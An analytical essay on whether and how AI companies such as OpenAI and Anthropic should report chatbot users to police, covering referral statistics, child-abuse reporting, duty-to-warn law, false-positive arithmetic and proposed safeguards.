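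If these accounts are accurate, the referral decision was only one of several failures. The model's trained refusals had also failed, and there were warning signs before the June flag. A court can order OpenAI to produce the complete logs, so it will be better placed to judge than readers of leaked extracts.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have saved anyone. The local police already knew of other worrying behaviour. They had gone to Van Rootselaar's home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point had confiscated guns there that were later returned. She used different guns in the attack. She also had a history of involuntary hospitalisation. The police would have learned from an OpenAI report that she was now describing gun violence at length, and they might have acted on it or only added it to the file.

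### More than 200 referrals

In its 30 October 2026 announcement of new limits on weapons information, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many involved a threat to a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

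Without an earlier figure, readers can't tell whether 200 referrals is a sharp increase after Tumbler Ridge or the usual number. It amounts to about one referral for every 4 million of the 800 million ChatGPT users that OpenAI reported in the spring. That ratio can't settle whether the company is too cautious or too quick to call the police, because the figure doesn't show how many of the 200 people were dangerous or how many dangerous people the company missed.

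Government agencies still contact OpenAI more often than the company contacts the police. OpenAI received 794 requests for user data in the first half of 2026, or about 400 a quarter, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Of these, 146 sought the content of users' accounts and 28 were emergency requests. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content and only one of the ten emergency requests.

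OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim about disrupted plots. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Rijo takes these details second-hand, from a Kyrgyz news site's summary of a BBC report.

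The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious defect, because a sentence about killing someone could be a plan, a line in a story the chatbot was helping to write, or an answer to a leading question, and the replies would often show which. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation before deciding on a referral, and the police and the defence need it at least as much.

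If the 54 days were continuous, his detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter started, and he can't be one of the 200. His case may still show that referrals can prevent violence, but it wouldn't be evidence of the quality of that batch. It is also too early to count the case as a success, because the charges are in dispute.

The second story, from the Florida TV station WPBF, is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. This may be the Florida case in which a man flagged by ChatGPT pleaded guilty to stalking. If so, it is the better example, because a guilty plea is much stronger evidence than an arrest. It would also suggest that OpenAI applies its test to stalkers as well as to people planning a massacre.

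Two cases chosen by OpenAI can't show how its referrals usually turn out. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. It says the report will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful addition would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real threat. OpenAI would need the police to share that information, and they may not always be willing or allowed to.

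### The separate channel for child sexual abuse

OpenAI handles suspected child sexual exploitation differently. US law requires companies to report it, once they become aware of it, to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Staff therefore don't have to decide whether anyone is in imminent danger. Detection is also more automated. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, the company's classifiers check text, images and audio in real time, and it uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. NCMEC reviews the reports and makes them available to police forces around the world.

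The volumes are far larger than 200 referrals a quarter. The figures for early 2024 come from Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and the rest from OpenAI.

| Period | CyberTipline reports from OpenAI | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

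Reports rose 79-fold in the first of these years and by another 69% in the second. Crime on ChatGPT is very unlikely to have grown anywhere near 79-fold. OpenAI was changing both its products and its detection methods. The Sora video app, for instance, came out in September 2025, too late for the 2025 figures in the table. There were more than three pieces of content per report in early 2024 and about one a year later, which suggests that OpenAI was finding different material or packaging it differently.

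Even within a single period, the number of reports is not a count of crimes or offenders. OpenAI explains that it may file several reports about one user, or about one picture that turns up in several places, and that it counts follow-up reports with new information on the worst cases. One report can also contain many images. The total also combines people who upload old material with people who try to make new images, whom an AI company's safeguards are uniquely placed to stop.

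The count also doesn't measure how accurately OpenAI detects abuse. It includes any harmless picture that OpenAI reported by mistake and excludes all the abuse it missed. If a company reported every flag, switching to a more precise classifier, such as OpenAI's new one, could halve its total and make it appear to be doing less.

Companies can also file huge numbers of reports that investigators can't use. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, and Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of them after checking its training data. None of Amazon's reports contained anything investigators could act on, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). More than 133,000 of the others had too little information to show what part AI had played. Just over 7,000 involved users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and about 30,000 more involved users who tried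 to make it from uploaded images and written prompts.

A case can go to the right police force only if it's clear where the suspect is. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names 12 companies that left the location unclear in more than half of their reports, including Amazon AI Services, the chatbot maker Character Technologies and xAI. OpenAI and Google are not on the list. NCMEC had seen significant improvements from Amazon and xAI by early 2026, but it doesn't report the same for Character Technologies. Google publishes the number of reports it makes, but not the share that involve AI.

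Poor reports send investigators after false leads, which leaves them less time for children in danger (The Washington Times, 2026). Of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, NCMEC identified more than 53,000, or about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

Report counts are also a poor way to compare companies. OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but it also runs popular image and video generators. Either company's total could change even if its users' behavior didn't, rising because the company lowered a threshold or falling because it stopped sending duplicates.

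## Whether AI companies should report users to the authorities

US law requires OpenAI to report child sexual abuse material, but the company decides for itself whether to tell the police about a user who seems to be planning an attack. Since Tumbler Ridge, many officials have wanted companies to report more. On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors asked OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

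### What a company may know that nobody else does

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Simple Justice's *Chatbot, The Snitch* (2025) includes the argument that many people confide in AI because they have no safe and affordable person to talk to. If a user describes a planned attack, the company may be the only one with any warning. It may also have unusually good evidence, because a chat includes the background and the back-and-forth as well as the question, legal experts told Waldvogel and De Vynck in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*.

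An AI company is probably rarely the only witness to signs that a user is planning an attack. Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) studied 63 active shooters for the FBI and found that they had shown an average of four or five worrying behaviours each to people around them. More than half had revealed their intentions to someone. But the police heard about the behaviour in only 41% of cases, so a company's report could still be the one that reaches them.

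A ban alone also does not protect the person a user is threatening. In Palm Beach County, Florida, OpenAI told the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, according to a police affidavit cited by TechSpot. Local police identified the woman and found that he had been sending her anonymous messages.

### The comparison with therapists

Supporters of a duty to report often cite *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 US states now impose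 a duty to warn or protect, 17 permit therapists to act but don't require it, and four recognise no such duty.

Lior wants courts to develop a narrow version of the therapist's duty for AI companies, limited roughly to conversations that their automated systems flag. Lior argues that this version may be easier to justify than the therapist's duty because technology companies owe their users less confidentiality. This argument is uncomfortable because it treats weak privacy protection as a reason to weaken it further.

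The comparison with therapists is poor in other ways. A therapist has training, knows the patient and can ask what he meant, while a reviewer at an AI company reads text from a stranger and can't ask anything. The company could have the chatbot ask, but then a product people use for comfort would be gathering information about them for the police. However, the reviewer sometimes has months of transcripts, which may contain more of the user's words than a therapist ever hears.

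Poddar's doctors did notify the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Nobody warned her. The referral failed, and an AI company can seldom warn the target because it usually doesn't know who the target is.

A broad legal duty to report might also encourage companies to stop looking for threats, since a company that never reads a threat can say it didn't know. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense. A pending lawsuit alleges that Jonathan Gavalas's Gemini account was flagged 38 times in five weeks before his suicide, and that Google never restricted it. Google could have restricted the account or alerted an emergency contact without involving the police.

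### Rare attacks and wrong predictions

Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million users is planning serious violence. A process that caught 90% of these 800 people and wrongly reported one innocent user in 10,000 would send the police 720 correct reports and about 80,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of the reports would be correct. OpenAI makes only a few hundred referrals a quarter, so its reviewers must be removing nearly all the false alarms, and probably some correct reports too.

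Low precision doesn't settle the matter, because a mistaken report and a missed attack do very different amounts of harm. Let B be the harm that a correct report prevents on average, and H the harm that a wrong one causes. Reporting a user does more good than harm if the probability p that the user is dangerous is high enough:

p > H / (B + H)

If the benefit of reporting a real threat (B) is 50 times the harm of reporting someone who isn't one (H), the company should report any user with more than about a 2% chance of being a threat. If B is four times H, the cut-off rises to 20%. Nobody can measure B or H well, but much of the argument is about their size. Supporters of reporting think of a prevented massacre, which makes B enormous. Opponents point out that the police may do nothing useful with a report, which lowers B, or may frighten or injure someone in a crisis, which raises H. This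 calculation also leaves out the harm to people who are never reported but stop confiding in anyone.

Even professionals with far more information than a chatbot company predict violence poorly. Fazel and colleagues (2012) pooled studies in which clinicians had used structured tools to assess 24,827 people, many of them prisoners or psychiatric patients. Of those rated moderate or high risk on the violence tools, 41% went on to be violent. Violence was common in these groups, so the same tools would do much worse on the general public.

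Threat assessment, in which a team investigates a particular threat, has a better record. Cornell and colleagues (2018) examined 1,865 threats by pupils in Virginia schools and found that the odds of a pupil trying to carry out a threat were about 12 times higher if the school's team had rated it serious. Those teams could interview people, which a chatbot company's reviewers can't do, so a referral makes more sense as a way to start such an assessment than as a verdict on the user.

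Automated detection has its own weaknesses. Chatbots recognise explicit statements of suicidal intent but are inconsistent with ambiguous ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. In one test, a chatbot treated a mention of wondering about death as a philosophical question. Chatbots may well be similarly inconsistent with veiled threats against other people.

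The best evidence on mass reporting comes from reports of child sexual abuse material. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports in 2024 through NCMEC, the American clearing house, and judged nearly half of them irrelevant under German criminal law, in part because the two countries' laws differ. Still, images are generally easier to judge than intentions, so a duty to report every suspicion of violence would probably produce worse results. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian cybersecurity law professor, calls such a rule "just not workable" because the police lack the capacity (The Canadian Press, *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026). But she wants the police to investigate when a company has real concerns about safety, even if the danger isn't imminent.

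### Harm to the people reported

A report can hurt someone who has done nothing wrong. In 2021 Google's software flagged a photo a San Francisco father had taken of his toddler's groin for a doctor. Google closed his account and reported him. The police concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, *The New York Times* reported the following year.

A police visit can be physically dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Between 2015 and 2024, roughly one in five people whom American police shot dead showed signs of mental illness, according to a *Washington Post* database. This is a good reason to refer suicidal users to crisis services instead of reporting them to the police. It is a weaker reason not to report a man who has bought a gun and named a victim. If he also seems suicidal, the company should tell the police so that they can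 send someone suitable.

Fear of the police could also stop people seeking help. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, cite research that found fewer views of sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance, but they acknowledge that this evidence is only an analogy. Therapists' duty to warn is a closer comparison. Edwards (2014) compared US states over time and estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws, which were meant to prevent violence, increased homicides by 5%, perhaps because dangerous patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided treating them. This single study of state-level data can't rule out other causes.

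Clear, narrow reporting rules seem likely to reassure people less than is usually argued, because few users read a company's policies and many more will hear about an arrest.

In September 2026 a Florida woman wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and police arrested her. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). She says she was using Claude as a diary, according to a Cybernews headline that Cheon and colleagues cite. Her message named a target and a weapon, so even a fairly strict test that required those details would probably have caught it. Angry private writing can look exactly like a plan, while fiction is often easier to recognise because a long conversation may contain characters and drafts.

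Anthropic may have been right to report her even if the state is wrong to punish her. The police could have spoken to her and checked whether she had a gun. She may not have committed a crime, because some laws on threats require that another person received the message or could have read it. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge review the case before prosecutors can use a referred conversation to punish someone for the conversation itself. Prosecutors could still use it as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules. Judicial review would reduce the harm of a mistaken report without making companies wait until they are certain before reporting.

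### A list that could grow

Once companies have a channel for reporting threats, governments may want to use it for other speech. After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said he wanted to understand which conversations the police were "currently blind to", 620 CKRM reported. He was talking about preventing tragedies, but another government could want to see conversations about protests or abortion.

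In 2024 Congress expanded the US duty to report child sexual abuse to include child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Both are serious crimes against children, so the expansion is also evidence that a reporting duty can grow without spreading to unrelated speech. The wording of company policies is a more immediate concern, because Anthropic and Microsoft can already report more than threats to life without a new law. Anthropic's policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property as well as to people, and Microsoft's allows the company to report crimes against itself, as Cheon and colleagues found.

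### What the law requires and allows

| Law | What it covers | Must the company report? |
|---|---|---|
| US child-protection law | Apparent child sexual abuse material that the company knows about | Yes, to the CyberTipline |
| US Stored Communications Act | Emergencies involving danger of death or serious physical injury | No, but it may |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | Yes, if the service counts as hosting |
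| Canada's Bill C-34 (not yet law) | Users who express an intention to kill or seriously hurt themselves or others | Not in the bill itself |

None of these laws requires a company to search all its users' chats. The US child-protection law explicitly does not require companies to look for abuse material. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report what it finds can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

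The Stored Communications Act generally bars email and storage providers from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. Its emergency exception lets them disclose those contents to the government if they believe in good faith that a dangerous emergency requires it without delay. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act covers both users' prompts and chatbots' replies, since courts have long treated what people type into a website as communications. Lawyers on a panel described by Perkins Coie agreed that many chatbots are probably covered. But Pfefferkorn notes that courts have not yet applied the Act's definitions to chatbots.

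If the Act doesn't apply to chatbots, companies are freer to report users because its general ban on disclosure doesn't bind them. If it does apply, reporting a user over an attack that is months away may not meet the test for the exception, which covers disclosure "without delay". OpenAI adopted a looser reading of "imminent" after it failed to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and reports made under that reading are harder to fit within the exception.

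A law that forced companies to scan chats could also make prosecutions harder. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated railways as agents of the government when they tested workers for drugs under federal rules. If Congress ordered OpenAI to search every chat, a defendant could argue that OpenAI had acted as the government's agent and searched without a warrant, and a court might exclude the evidence.

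Even voluntary scanning can cause problems in court. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had looked at them first. Other appeals courts have disagreed. The ruling gives companies a practical reason, besides fairness, to have a person read material before they report it to the authorities.

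Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime need only be "likely to take place", which is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible". The conversations that OpenAI's staff debated before Tumbler Ridge might have met the EU threshold.

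A hosting service stores information at a user's request. A chatbot saves conversations, but people use it mainly to generate replies, so it is unclear whether it counts. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function and custom versions, the Sora video generator and a developer forum. It also refers to users' complaints under Article 16, another rule for hosting services. OpenAI therefore seems to accept that at least some of these services are hosts, but it doesn't say which or mention Article 18 in the letter.

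### Canada's unfinished bill

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. It covers chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's Bill C-34* (2026). If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone else, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. A mistaken interruption might annoy a novelist writing a violent scene, but it does far less harm than a mistaken call to the police.

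The text of Bill C-34, published by the Parliament of Canada, doesn't oblige a company to contact the police about violence. The company must disclose the criteria, "if any", that it uses to decide when to contact them, and report how many times it did so and which agencies it contacted. The cabinet could add measures for these emergencies by regulation, and these might include contacting the police. DLA Piper, in *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), expects the regulations to take years.

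British Columbia had asked for a duty to report violent content, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, regretted that Bill C-34 lacked one, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). By contrast, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns of self-censorship and suggests that the bill's term "crisis intervention service" could include the police. The wording doesn't rule that out, so Parliament should specify which services the term covers.

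On 23 October, the bill was still awaiting its second-reading debate, Griffin (2026) reported in *‘Waiting too long’*. By 5 December, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### Cheating, harassment, deepfakes and guns

Cheating almost never justifies calling the police. It puts nobody in danger, so a correct report prevents little harm, and a student could lose a degree over a false one. A university that provides its own chatbot could check for misuse if it tells students beforehand. An AI company would have the best reason to contact an exam board if a user uploaded a secret paper before the exam, because the board could replace the paper without having to identify or punish anyone.

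In a harassment case, the company should consider the victim's wishes as well as the danger. Some victims want the police involved immediately, while others fear that an official visit will provoke the harasser or have other reasons to avoid the police. The company normally can't ask victims what they want, because it doesn't know who they are, and a message from a stranger saying that someone has been writing about them could be terrifying.

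A credible threat of violence should override this uncertainty, as it did in the Palm Beach case. For insults and unwanted messages, the company can ban the user and keep the records so the police can obtain them if the victim complains. When a victim contacts the company, as Jane Doe says she did, it can ask her what she wants.

Whether a company should report an intimate deepfake depends most on the victim's age. A US company must report apparent abuse images of children, and the law makes no exception for a 14-year-old who fabricates an explicit picture of a classmate. His case enters the same system as an adult offender's, and the police and prosecutors then decide whether to treat him differently. Canada already has a separate reporting law for child abuse material, which Bill C-34 would leave in place.

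Automatically reporting fake nudes of adults would have a serious drawback, because the police could see the picture before the woman in it knew it existed. The company can block the picture and ban the user without reporting him. A referral makes more sense if he threatens to publish the picture, demands money or is also stalking her. If the picture is already on social media, removing it quickly will often help her more than a referral. Bill C-34 would give platforms 24 hours to take down such images, including realistic fakes that show an identifiable person "nearly nude". That could cover some of the bikini edits that the American removal law misses.

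A request for a gun design is weak evidence of a crime, because private gunmaking is legal in many US states. If a company reported everyone who asked for a pistol frame design, it would send the police the names of many hobbyists who had broken no law, and it would often have to guess which state's law applied. A company has better reason to refer a user who combines a design request with a threat, or who says he is making guns to sell to people who can't legally own them. Similarly, the 21 prosecutors want chatbots to refuse to give anyone instructions for building untraceable guns, but they ask companies to refer only serious threats.

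### Ways to limit the mistakes

A high threshold is the simplest protection against false reports, but it can miss dangerous people who haven't chosen a date. Cheon and colleagues would normally require a serious, imminent threat to an identifiable person, place or group. They would make an exception if the conversation reveals concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon, and a human has confirmed that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. This standard is clearer than OpenAI's broad use of "imminent", but it might still have missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter, depending on what her chats contained.

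No company publishes rules this specific. Cheon and colleagues read 27 policy documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks to people and stated that human reviewers decide. But OpenAI's privacy policy lets it share data with governments for much broader reasons, so whether that limit applies depends on which document takes priority. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks, including one who had allegedly threatened its chief executive, without publishing a threshold for either report.

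Review by an independent panel would help with conflicts of interest, since a company might report someone to avoid a lawsuit or stay silent to avoid bad publicity. The company's own staff would still have to handle emergencies, such as an attack due in an hour, but the panel could take a day over cases with no clear date, which are often the hardest. OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter come to about two a day, so a small panel could also check every one afterwards. It should review the cases that staff decided not to report too, or it will miss those that should have been reported.

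Telling users that the company has reported them gives them a chance to correct a mistake. The company would have to wait until the danger had passed, and sometimes until an investigation had ended. None of the six companies promises such notice. Google and Meta already promise delayed notice when the government requests a user's data in an emergency, so the idea is practical. A user planning an attack would learn that the company was watching, but by then the police would already know about him.

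Audits can check whether a company follows its own rules. If an auditor read 300 randomly chosen cases that staff had declined to report and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. Even at 1%, 10,000 declined cases would include 100 that the company should have reported. Auditors would also have to read private chats, so the company should remove names from them wherever possible.

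Published error rates would help most to settle whether companies report too many people or too few. If the police told OpenAI that 60 of its 200 referrals in a quarter involved a real threat, its precision would be 30%, give or take about six points. Police forces would have to agree on what counts as a real threat, and a man who abandons his plan after an officer visits might look like a false alarm. Bill C-34 would make companies publish the number of their referrals but not how many were justified. The committee could still add that requirement when it considers amendments.
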